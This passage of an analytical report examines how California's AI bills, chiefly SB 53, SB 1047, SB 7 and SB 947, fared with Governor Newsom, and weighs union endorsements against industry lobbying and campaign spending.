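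The Chamber of Progress made the broadest case against the bill. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that companies would waste effort planning for speculative misuse, and that published reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in a model. Part of its letter was out of date, because the $100 million threshold for computing costs that it criticized is not in the September text. Its complaint about paperwork for startups was also weaker by then, since a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million had to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

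Opposition was milder than in 2024 mainly because SB 53 was a milder bill. It could not block a model's release, and it created no new liability for harm a model caused. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, emphasized both points while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Wiener had also appealed directly to the major AI companies, according to Politico. Neither Politico nor KQED mentioned any Democrat in Congress asking for a veto this time, so Newsom did not face the same division in his own party.

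### The final votes and Newsom's reasons

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 29 to 8 the next day, according to the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate floor analysis gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, but staff finished the analysis on the night of the vote and marked the roll call as unavailable. SB 53 did about as well in the Senate as SB 1047 had (30–9) and got 11 more votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly. Both margins were large enough to override a veto, though that probably put little pressure on Newsom.

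Newsom received the bill on September 23 and signed it six days later. According to Politico, he had already hinted at an event with former President Bill Clinton in New York that he would sign it.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) gives the working group report as one of his main reasons for signing, calling it "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". The group's leaders said in Newsom's announcement that the law moved toward the principles in their report. They did not mention that legislators had dropped the audit requirement, although their report had called outside assessment essential.

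His other main reason was the lack of national AI safety standards. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led a Republican effort in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. It failed to get into that summer's large budget bill, but Cruz promised to try again, according to Politico. The proposed moratorium would have lasted 10 years, as one of SB 53's sponsors noted in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025). If Congress had passed it, California might have been unable to enforce a law like SB 53. The threat of another attempt gave Newsom a reason to offer Congress a model.

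Newsom asked the legislature to align the law with any national standards that were at least as protective, taking care not to present it as a permanent alternative to federal rules. For incident reporting, the law already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. This arrangement partly met the demand for national rules from companies such as OpenAI.

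These reasons are believable, but they do not resolve Newsom's objections to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, and its strictest duties apply to even fewer companies because of the revenue test. The three trade associations pointed this out in their September letter, citing their position on SB 1047. The final bill also does not take account of whether a company uses a model in a high-risk setting.

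Those objections should have troubled Newsom again in 2025 if they had decided the matter in 2024. The burden on companies, the evidence he could cite and his own part in the drafting had all changed. The change in burden was probably the most important. Newsom's announcement quotes him saying that the law protects communities while ensuring that California's AI industry "continues to thrive", and much of the rest lists the industry's achievements in the state. He had expressed the same concern for the industry shortly before vetoing SB 1047. The report could have supported a stronger law, and for seven weeks in the summer it supported a stronger version of the bill.

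Newsom may also have benefited politically from signing. Politico called him a likely 2028 presidential candidate and suggested that the law could help distinguish him from President Trump, whose administration was trying to speed up AI development. SB 53 let Newsom take credit for regulating AI without fighting the largest AI companies. Ambition is therefore a more plausible motive for the signing than for the veto of SB 1047, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced him.

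### Where unions appear

Newsom did not mention unions in his signing message or his announcement. He credited the experts, and Wiener thanked Newsom and his administration.

Wiener's September press release quoted eight supporters, none from a union: three university researchers, three technology founders, the leader of AI work at Common Sense Media, and the leader of the Omidyar Network. Economic Security Project, a sponsor of the bill, credited "AI companies, researchers, celebrities, and civil society groups" with backing it. "Civil society" can include unions, but the group would probably have named labor, as it did celebrities, if it had thought labor was important.

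Politico and KQED did not mention unions in their reports on the signing either. Johnson named the Service Employees International Union as one of the bill's supporters but did not say it had any influence.

No public document shows that Wiener made an amendment at a union's request. He made the September changes in response to opponents, and one of them, which removed whistleblower protection for contractors, went against labor's usual interests. The provisions that gave unions seats on the CalCompute consortium survived, but SB 1047 had included a similar provision, so the unions did not need to win them in 2025.

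Unions may have made a difference despite this silence. The sponsors needed to reassure a governor who worried about the AI industry, and a technology founder was a better messenger for that than a union official. Union support may also have made it easier for some Assembly members to vote yes, although none is known to have said so. But the public record explains Newsom's signature without the unions. His own experts could endorse the bill, the biggest companies could accept it, and nothing suggests that he needed labor's encouragement to sign it.

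### The law in late 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, along with the Department of Technology's first advice on updating the law's definitions. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems starting in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The framework is voluntary, so it only partly replaces the audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

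## What happened to the AI bills that unions sponsored themselves?

Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The Labor Federation had sponsored SB 7, a larger commitment than any union made to either frontier AI bill. The Federation tried again in 2026 with a narrower version, SB 947, and national union leaders warned Newsom that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed SB 947 and most of the other AI bills that unions had prioritized that year.

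### SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act"

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 7 to regulate employers' use of automated decision systems. The Labor Federation and the Teamsters co-sponsored it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to "deactivate" a gig worker by cutting off their access to an app. If an employer relied mainly on a system, a human reviewer would have had to consider any other relevant evidence, such as personnel files. Employers would also have had to notify workers in writing 30 days before using a new system for most decisions about their jobs. The bill covered contractors as well as employees, and state and local governments as well as businesses, according to an analysis the Office of Senate Floor Analyses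 published after the veto.

Supporters could point to people who had already lost work because of software. The Assembly floor analysis describes a software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error and locked him out of the office. He missed three weeks' pay before the company corrected the mistake. SB 1047 and SB 53 were about catastrophes that had not happened, so their supporters had no comparable cases.

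The union coalition behind SB 7 was much larger than the one behind either frontier AI bill. *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), an October 3 letter asking Newsom to sign, has 37 signatories, led by the Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez. Nineteen are unions or union bodies, representing teachers, nurses, firefighters, machinists, film crews and auto workers, among others. SEIU California and UFCW's Western States Council signed. SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers did not, but a missing signature is weak evidence of a union's position, since the Teamsters did not sign either and they were co-sponsoring the bill. Wiener voted for SB 7 in committee and on the Senate floor.

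The opposition to SB 7 was also broader. By June, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had labelled the bill a "Cost Driver" (Webster, 2025). On September 18, CalChamber and more than 50 other organisations asked Newsom to veto it in *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025). TechNet was among them, but most had nothing to do with building AI. They included grocers, hospitals, winegrape growers, car washes and dozens of local chambers of commerce. SB 53 placed its main duties on a few very large developers, whereas almost any employer in the state might have had to comply with SB 7.

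CalChamber's best argument was about the advance notices. The bill applied to any tool that helped with a decision about pay, schedules or tasks, so a small shop with ordinary scheduling software might have had to send them. Workers would probably have stopped reading the notices if they got one for every such tool. CalChamber also objected to giving contractors the same rights as employees, and to handing over data that might be confidential. It suggested limiting notices to serious decisions, such as dismissal or discipline, made with little human involvement.

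By then, the Assembly had already amended the bill to remove workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct errors in their data and sue. The amendments also exempted the vendors that sell the systems and set the civil penalty at a flat $500. The business coalition still opposed the amended bill.

The Assembly passed SB 7 on September 11 by 45 votes to 17, only four more than it needed, and the Senate accepted the amendments 28–9 the next day. SB 53, which unions had endorsed but not sponsored, got 59 votes in the Assembly the day after SB 7 passed there.

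### The veto of October 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated use of these systems, but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". According to the trade publication HR Dive, he thought the bill's "overly broad restrictions" might deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers, and that it failed "to directly address incidents of misuse". He also expected forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency to address some of the same issues.

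The objection to the notices was reasonable and similar to CalChamber's. The complaint about misuse is harder to understand, because the bill would have banned dismissal by software alone and using these systems to punish workers for exercising their legal rights. His point about rewards may refer to a clause that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main data for automated decisions, including those on pay and promotion.

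CalChamber (2025) said it was "grateful the Governor heard the concerns" of its coalition. The legislature did not override the veto of SB 7, and the official history in the California Legislature's *Employment* (2025) lists the veto as sustained on March 2, 2026. The bill had received 45 votes in the Assembly, nine short of the two-thirds needed for an override.

Newsom did support other parts of labor's agenda. On September 30, the day after he signed SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) announced that he had signed AB 288, another bill the Federation sponsored. It lets a state board take up unfair treatment of workers who are trying to unionize when the National Labor Relations Board fails to act. The Federation said Newsom signed all its other key priority bills that year. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he vetoed several AI bills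 that unions backed in 2025, so the Federation's claim depends on which bills it counted as priorities.

### The warning of February 2026

On February 4, 2026, Gonzalez held a news conference near the state Capitol with Liz Shuler, the president of the national AFL-CIO, and the heads of five state labor federations. The five included leaders from Iowa, a traditional early state in presidential primaries, and from Georgia and North Carolina, which wanted earlier places in the calendar, according to a CalMatters report reprinted by Local News Matters. Gonzalez said union members would have little motivation "to walk precincts for somebody who won't engage working class voters" on what was taking their jobs. Charlie Wishman, the president of the Iowa federation, said Newsom should expect questions about his record on AI and workers before that state's caucuses.

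The Federation's background paper for the event cited a specific grievance, the veto of SB 7, according to CalMatters' *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*, a column by Dan Walters. The organisers called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today". The paper was about surveillance, wages and the replacement of workers, whereas people concerned about AI safety often use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival.

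Bringing leaders from other states made sense because Newsom was widely expected to run for president in 2028, when union volunteers in early states could matter a great deal. California's unions could no longer threaten his re-election, since he was in his last year as governor and could not run again. The threat was fairly vague because Gonzalez described what members might feel like doing and did not promise that the Federation would oppose him. The national AFL-CIO, rather than the Federation, decides on presidential endorsements.

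Newsom had reasons to resist. The state expected an $18 billion deficit and increasingly relied on tax revenue from AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that week that hurting the industry's "bottom line" would also hurt the state, and that she would not want to be a governor who caused a recession while considering a run for federal office. Technology companies were also spending heavily. Meta spent $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total yet, and had just put $65 million into political committees supporting pro-AI candidates. These sums covered many issues, and state records do not show how much any company spent on lobbying the governor.

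Newsom spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers "without killing jobs or innovation".

### The 2026 bills

Gonzalez announced that the Federation would sponsor or support two dozen AI bills that year. The best known was SB 947, McNerney's second attempt at the No Robo Bosses Act. Even in February it was narrower than SB 7, because it no longer required employers to notify workers before using a system to discipline or dismiss them, a change CalMatters described as "a nod to Newsom".

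SB 947 lost more provisions on its way through the legislature. An earlier version of Johnson's article, Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), lists an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors. Legislators had also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections the year before. "It should be a stronger bill," Gonzalez said of SB 947, though she still thought it important that no algorithm could fire someone without human oversight.

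The narrowed final bill kept the ban on dismissing or disciplining workers by software alone, and the requirement that a human check decisions that relied mainly on software. Employers must also tell workers when they have used a system in such a decision. This is close to the limit on notices that CalChamber, the bill's main opponent, had proposed in 2025, but it still opposed SB 947. It cited compliance costs and possible penalties, as it did against SB 951, a bill on layoffs caused by AI, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

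It may have won over some legislators. In late August the Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, with eight more votes in favor than SB 7 had received, and the Senate gave it final approval by 28 to 10, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

Shuler wrote to Newsom in September about nine AI bills that unions wanted him to sign. She called them "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI" and said they left room for adjustment as the technology advanced. He signed seven and vetoed two. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed five laws he signed on September 30, his last day to act, and others from earlier that month:

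| Law | Union sponsor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Requires human oversight when employers use AI to discipline or dismiss workers |
| SB 951 | Labor Federation | Adds information about AI to the advance notices that employers must give before mass layoffs |
| AB 1331 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Bans surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems |
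| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | Keeps decisions about patient care with licensed professionals |
| SB 928 | California Faculty Association | Stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people |
| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request |

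Some of these laws do less than unions first wanted. AB 1331, a 2025 bill, would have barred employers from monitoring workers in private, off-duty areas and required them to turn off surveillance tools during off-duty hours. It failed to get enough votes that fall, and the law Newsom signed a year later covers bathrooms.

The two vetoed bills concerned health care. AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation if they overrode an AI system's recommendation, and SB 903 would have restricted the use of AI in mental health care. Newsom objected that AB 2575 would make the Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards outside that office's expertise, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on Azra Bihorac's blog Nonalgorithmic. He found SB 903's restrictions too broad, the same objection he had made to SB 7. He particularly objected to a requirement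 that professionals approve routine screening results, but he invited further work on the subject.

### Why he signed them

Newsom publicly cited the protection of workers and federal inaction as his reasons for signing the laws. AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families", he said in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The day before, President Trump had announced a voluntary accord in which technology leaders promised to police themselves. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," Newsom told reporters, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also left open the possibility of calling a special legislative session on AI.

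The unions credited their own organizing. "When working people organize, we get results," Gonzalez said in the Federation's release. Shuler said the bills had become law despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign" and millions of dollars spent against them, but the release gives no figures or sources for that spending.

The February threat probably helped. Newsom evidently wanted credit from labor this time. He signed the bills with labor leaders and workers beside him, and his announcement quoted Gonzalez praising the bills. He had not mentioned unions when he signed SB 53 a year earlier.

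But the threat did not make Newsom agree to everything. He vetoed the two health care bills on the same day, and earlier in September he had rejected bills on pensions and working from home. *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) reports that those vetoes angered some unions. The change to SB 947 therefore seems at least as important as the threat, because SB 947 left out the advance notices that had been his first objection to SB 7.

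Politics outside Sacramento had also changed. Johnson reported that a series of hacks by AI systems had filled the headlines, and that Americans told pollsters job loss was their main reason for worrying about AI. A Democrat preparing to run for president could attract voters by contrasting his laws with Trump's accord, regardless of what the unions threatened. All of this happened in the same few months, so nobody can say with confidence which factor was decisive.

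The unions did not offer him an endorsement in return. An AFL-CIO spokesperson, Steve Smith, told Johnson it was too soon to discuss one.

### How the effort compared

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions' role | Endorsed | Endorsed | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Known appeals to Newsom | SAG-AFTRA's letter; its leaders' signatures on the artists' letter | None | Letter from 19 labor bodies and 18 allies | Shuler's letter; news conference with leaders from five other states |
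| Threat to withhold support | None known | None known | None known | Yes, over AI bills in general |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 | 45–17 | 53–14 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 | 28–9 | 28–10 |
| Newsom's decision | Vetoed | Signed | Vetoed | Signed |

The Federation had only backed other groups' work on SB 53, but as a sponsor of SB 7 it led the coalition and was the first to sign the appeal to Newsom. After Newsom vetoed SB 7, the Federation returned with a new bill and cited the veto as a reason to question his candidacy. Nobody in the labor movement is known to have done anything similar after he vetoed SB 1047.

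In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, for which unions had done little, and vetoed SB 7, for which they had done much more. But SB 7 was the harder bill to sign, because it would have required employers across the state to change how they managed people, while SB 53 mostly wrote a few companies' existing practice into law.

SB 7 and SB 947 are a better comparison because they had the same author, subject and main sponsor. The unions got SB 947 signed after making a larger public threat and asking for less. They kept the rule that a human must be involved in firing someone, but gave up the advance notices, the right to sue and the protection of contractors.

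## How much did union endorsement count against industry and venture capital?

Union endorsement may have helped SB 1047 through the Assembly, but it seems to have made little difference to Newsom's decision on either bill. Three labor bodies backed both bills, yet he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which had different contents and met weaker industry resistance. This comparison rests on very few cases, however, and it is almost as hard to prove that the industry's money decided anything.

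### Ten bills compared

The ten bills below all reached Newsom with some union backing.

| Bill | Unions' role | Industry opposition at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 (2024), replicas of living performers | SAG-AFTRA and the Labor Federation sponsored it | None on record by July; record companies in support | Signed |
| AB 1836 (2024), replicas of dead performers | SAG-AFTRA sponsored it | CalChamber, TechNet and film studios opposed it in July, before the author agreed to changes; final positions unclear | Signed |
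| SB 1047 (2024), frontier models | Five labor bodies endorsed it | Very strong: developers, investors and trade associations | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025), frontier models | Three labor bodies endorsed it | Moderate: nine business groups, four of them conditionally; no leading developer | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025), automated management | The Labor Federation and the Teamsters sponsored it | Very strong: CalChamber and more than 50 other organisations | Vetoed |
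| SB 683 (2025), quick court orders over stolen likenesses | No union sponsor; SAG-AFTRA welcomed it | Weak: some free-speech objections | Signed |
| SB 947 (2026), automated management | The Labor Federation and the Teamsters sponsored it | CalChamber still opposed | Signed |
| SB 951 (2026), layoffs caused by AI | The Labor Federation sponsored it | CalChamber opposed | Signed |
| AB 2575 and SB 903 (2026), AI in health care | Both on the unions' list of priorities | Unclear | Vetoed |

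CalChamber objected to an early version of AB 2602, and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the studios, wanted amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adopting many of them. By July 2024, nobody had filed timely opposition and the Recording Industry Association of America had registered support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024). OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024) reports that SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, emphasized the studios' neutrality when the bill went to Newsom.

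The Senate committee described AB 2602 as building on the settlement of the 2023 strike, so the studios had accepted the bill's main idea in a contract before any legislator voted on it. SAG-AFTRA's power mattered here, but the union had exercised it mostly through the strike. It has no comparable power over the companies that train frontier models, because it can't stop their work by striking.

AB 1836 was more contentious. The MPA feared it would encourage lawsuits against filmmakers who tell true stories about dead people. It objected to a clause that limited the bill's exemptions to uses the First Amendment already protected. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to delete the clause and widen the exemption for biographical works, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024).

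SB 683 had the least union involvement of the ten bills and the easiest passage. The California Legislature's *SB 683* (2025) lists its author as its only source, and LegiScan's *CA SB683* (2025) lists final votes of 76–0 and 39–0. SAG-AFTRA thanked Newsom and two senators after he signed it (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* (2025)). In the same round of decisions, he vetoed a related bill that would have required warnings on tools for making digital replicas, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

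### What follows from the comparison

The Labor Federation, SEIU California and the Iron Workers supported both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, so their support cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW backed only SB 1047, and the one known union appeal to Newsom over a frontier bill was also for SB 1047. These differences count against the view that union support was decisive.

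SB 53 also required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, and they fought it much less. Both differences would be expected to help SB 53, but their effects are hard to separate. Companies presumably resisted SB 53 less because it required less of them, and Newsom might have signed such a mild bill even if they had fought it hard. So although the comparison between the two bills counts against union influence, it doesn't prove that industry lobbying caused the veto of SB 1047.

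Across all ten bills, strong opposition correlates fairly well with vetoes, but Newsom signed SB 947 and SB 951 over CalChamber's objections. Opposition did not guarantee a veto in a wider set of bills either. CalChamber (2024) lists the outcomes of the bills that mattered most to business that year, including 15 labor and employment measures that it opposed to the end, in some cases conditionally. Eight died in the legislature, and seven reached Newsom, who signed five and vetoed two.

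One of the five was SB 399, which protects workers who refuse to attend their employer's meetings about politics, religion or unions. CalChamber had labelled it a "job killer". Newsom was therefore willing to defy organised business on an issue that mattered to unions in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. Seven bills are a small sample, and unions may not have cared about all of them, but the count makes it hard to argue that Newsom simply did what business asked.

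CalChamber dropped its opposition to four other labor bills after they were amended. One died in the legislature, and Newsom signed the other three. He also signed AB 2013, on disclosing the data used to train AI, after its author narrowed it to high-level summaries and CalChamber stopped opposing it. Getting opponents to drop their objections seems more likely to win a signature than adding another supporter.

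### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

Ten bills are far too few to detect a modest but useful effect. Suppose a union's endorsement raised a bill's chance of being signed from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need nearly 400 endorsed bills and as many unendorsed ones. Newsom decides on roughly a thousand bills a year, so a researcher could attempt this using bills on all subjects, but would still have to account for the fact that unions choose which bills to endorse.

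There is also no frontier bill without union support to compare with these two. SB 53 might have passed just as easily without the unions, or it might have looked like the project of a few AI safety groups and lost votes.

Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills that the legislature passed in the final days of its 2024 session, according to CalMatters (2025), so about 82% became law. At that rate, SB 53's signature needs no special explanation. Johnson counted seven signatures on the unions' nine priority AI bills in 2026, or 78%, which is slightly below the 2024 rate. The unions may still have done well, because their bills were more controversial than most.

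Counting signatures also leaves out what authors gave up to get them. SB 947 no longer had the advance notices that Newsom had objected to in SB 7, and SB 53 had lost its audit requirement before it reached him. The likelihood of a veto can lead authors to change a bill even if the governor never vetoes it. The table therefore probably overstates the unions' success and understates the industry's.

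A supporter can matter without being decisive. If ten organisations each made SB 53 slightly more likely to pass, removing all ten might have changed the outcome even though removing any one of them would not have.

### The legislature and the governor

Unions had their best chance of making a difference in the Assembly in August 2024. SB 1047 got 48 votes and needed 41, so it would have failed if eight supporters had stayed away. Members already knew that SEIU supported it, and the Iron Workers had registered support in the spring. A powerful union's position could plausibly have reassured eight Democrats who were hearing from Nancy Pelosi that the bill was harmful, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

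Other AI bills that CalChamber opposed did worse that year. AB 2930, on automated decision tools, and AB 3211, on marking AI-generated content, both stalled in the Senate on August 31. Two others, on training data and pricing algorithms, failed earlier. SB 1047 passed the Legislature despite CalChamber's opposition, but it also had three committed sponsors and a persistent author, so unions can claim only part of the credit.

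By contrast, SB 53 could have lost 18 of its 59 Assembly votes and still passed, so union support there was helpful but not necessary.

Unions generally seem to do well in the legislature. CalMatters found that in the 2023–24 session, SEIU and the California Teachers Association each got their way on nearly 70% of the bills on which they took a position, while corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the choice of bills, since a group can raise its success rate by supporting bills that would pass anyway.

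CalMatters also left the governor's decision out of its count. It counted a supporter as successful if the bill passed both chambers, even if Newsom then vetoed it, and an opponent as successful only if the bill died in the legislature. By that rule, SB 1047 was a win for SEIU and a loss for the companies that opposed it, even though they got the veto they wanted. The 70% figure is therefore evidence about legislators and does not show how often unions persuade Newsom.

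Legislators and governors have different reasons to listen to a union. An Assembly member may need its endorsement and volunteers in the next election, and usually has little time to study a bill on frontier models. Newsom had a large staff and a direct interest in the state's tax revenue. Labor's main leverage over him was his hope of becoming president, but nobody in labor is known to have used that leverage for either frontier bill.

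### The money

Lobbying spending in California reached a record $540 million across all subjects in 2024, according to CalMatters. The figures below come from CalMatters' analyses of state filings, except the half-year figures, which come from *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for regulation.

| Organisation | Lobbying in 2024 | Lobbying in 2025 |
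|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 million, including $7 million paid to the Computer and Communications Industry Association | More than $3.5 million |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association | Nearly $7.4 million, including Google's $7 million | $60,000 in the first half |
| Meta | No figure | At least $4.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |
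| Andreessen Horowitz | Less than in 2025 | $300,000, its highest total yet |
| TechNet | No figure | About $200,000 in the first half |
| Chamber of Progress | No figure | About $200,000 in the first half |
| SEIU | Nearly $3.4 million | No figure |
| Every other union except the California Teachers Association | $1 million or less each | No figure |

In 2024, SEIU spent about 24 times as much on lobbying in California as OpenAI did, and more than 11 times as much as Andreessen Horowitz. Its larger budget didn't necessarily give it an advantage over either company on SB 1047, because it was working on hundreds of bills. Spread evenly over just 200 of them, its budget would come to $17,000 a bill. OpenAI lobbied on far fewer subjects.

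Google is the clearest case of a company spending heavily while SB 1047 was pending. It spent more on state lobbying in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, most of it between July and September. CalMatters reported that Google was fighting AI regulation and a bill to make technology companies pay for news, and that it got its way on both. California does not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they were paid to work on or which officials they met, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Google spent on each issue.

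Google's payments to the trade association also appear twice in the state's data, once when Google paid the association and again when the association spent the money. Adding up the 2024 column would therefore overstate the industry's spending.

Most of the campaign money came after the veto of SB 1047, so it can't help explain that decision. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence state politics in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million. In July 2025, it put $20 million into its own committee to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to a committee called California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year.

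In August 2025, Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators. The donations came a few weeks before the final votes on SB 53 and SB 7, but more than 50 AI bills have been before the legislature since December 2024. Any of those bills could have prompted the donations, as could a general wish for good relations with legislators.

Officials can also ask companies to give to charities and other nonprofits. California calls these gifts "behested payments". Meta made 34 of them in 2025, totaling $1.2 million, at the request of officials including Newsom. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said these payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". Google made one, for $10,000, at Scott Wiener's request while SB 53 was pending. That payment is weak evidence of influence, because the amount is tiny for either side and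 Google never registered a position on the bill.

Advertising is sometimes easier to trace. Tech Oversight reported that TechNet paid for ads against AB 1064, a 2025 bill on children's use of chatbots that Newsom later vetoed. It also reported that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $50,000 over three months on more than 90 online ads in California. Tech Oversight did not link those ads to SB 53.

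National spending is less directly connected to these bills. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Sludge (2026) reported that most of one AI political committee's advertisements about candidates did not mention AI. Such a committee can make politicians wary of regulating AI without taking a position on a bill.

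The industry's election money may work this way in California too. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that a large fund worries even legislators who have never received any of it or had it spent against them, because a company might use it against them later. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant, thought $39 million was "not a huge amount" for statewide politics. Both can be right, since the money could frighten a legislator in a marginal seat but matter little to a governor with a national following.

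Lobbying reports also leave out unions' ability to mobilize voters. But that ability influences officials only if they believe a union will use it, and no union suggested it would do so over a frontier AI bill.

### What political scientists have found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of the question, followed a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. Leech and Pfaff note in a later paper that the team followed the issues over four years. Random selection matters because famous fights are mostly unusual. According to slides by Baumgartner (2008), the team identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. It also identified 2,221 important advocates, 40% of whom were government officials.

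About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2015) reports from the same data that the side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more money from political action committees won 50% of the time.

The frontier bills fit this pattern. In 2024, a former House speaker and eight House Democrats opposed SB 1047, and Newsom's staff had not engaged with Wiener. In 2025, Newsom's own experts supplied the plan for SB 53, and his office helped settle its wording. On this reading, the change in official allies affected the outcome more than any union's letter did.

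However, the 78% doesn't measure the effect of having official allies. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials have limited time and put it into causes they expect to win. If so, having powerful allies is partly a sign that a side was already ahead. Newsom's office is an extreme example, because it was SB 53's ally and also decided whether to sign it.

The finding on money also needs care, because both sides of a federal dispute often include rich organisations whose spending can cancel out. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few interests at the top can still usually get what they want, especially when they are defending existing policy. SB 1047's opponents were defending existing policy, so they needed to stop the bill only once, while its supporters had to get it through both chambers and then signed by Newsom.

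Evidence from Washington around 2000 is an imperfect guide to Sacramento. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in California's legislature, and the governor signs most of the bills it passes. Policy is therefore easier to change there than in Congress, and unions are closer to the party in power.

Mahoney and Baumgartner also summarise a theory by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff that helps distinguish the unions' contribution from the sponsors'. According to the theory, lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing the information and staff time needed to push a bill. The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 did this for Wiener. The unions gave their names and a few sentences of testimony, which saved his office very little work.

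### The best case for union influence

Most of the other organisations behind the frontier bills worked on AI or technology, so an undecided legislator could have dismissed SB 1047 as the project of a small movement worried about unlikely disasters. SEIU was harder to dismiss because it represents hospital workers and state employees, had no money at stake in the bill, and deals with Democrats on other subjects every week.

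Only three of the 56 entries on SB 53's final list of supporters in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis were labor bodies, but the committee mentioned "labor" in its one-sentence description of who backed the bill. Busy members are more likely to have read that sentence than the list, so a few names can change how a coalition looks.

Research gives this argument some support. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that officials respond more to how all the groups line up on an issue than to any one group's resources. They also cite a study by Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz, based on hundreds of interviews, which found that groups have more influence when they are at the center of a network of lobbyists. SEIU and the Labor Federation are much closer to the center of Sacramento's lobbying network than an AI research nonprofit is.

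Unions could also plausibly claim to speak for the public. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reports a Gallup poll, released in September 2025, in which 80% of Americans wanted rules to protect them from AI even if that slowed innovation. A politician may take such a poll more seriously when an organisation with hundreds of thousands of members makes the same demand.

### The best case against it

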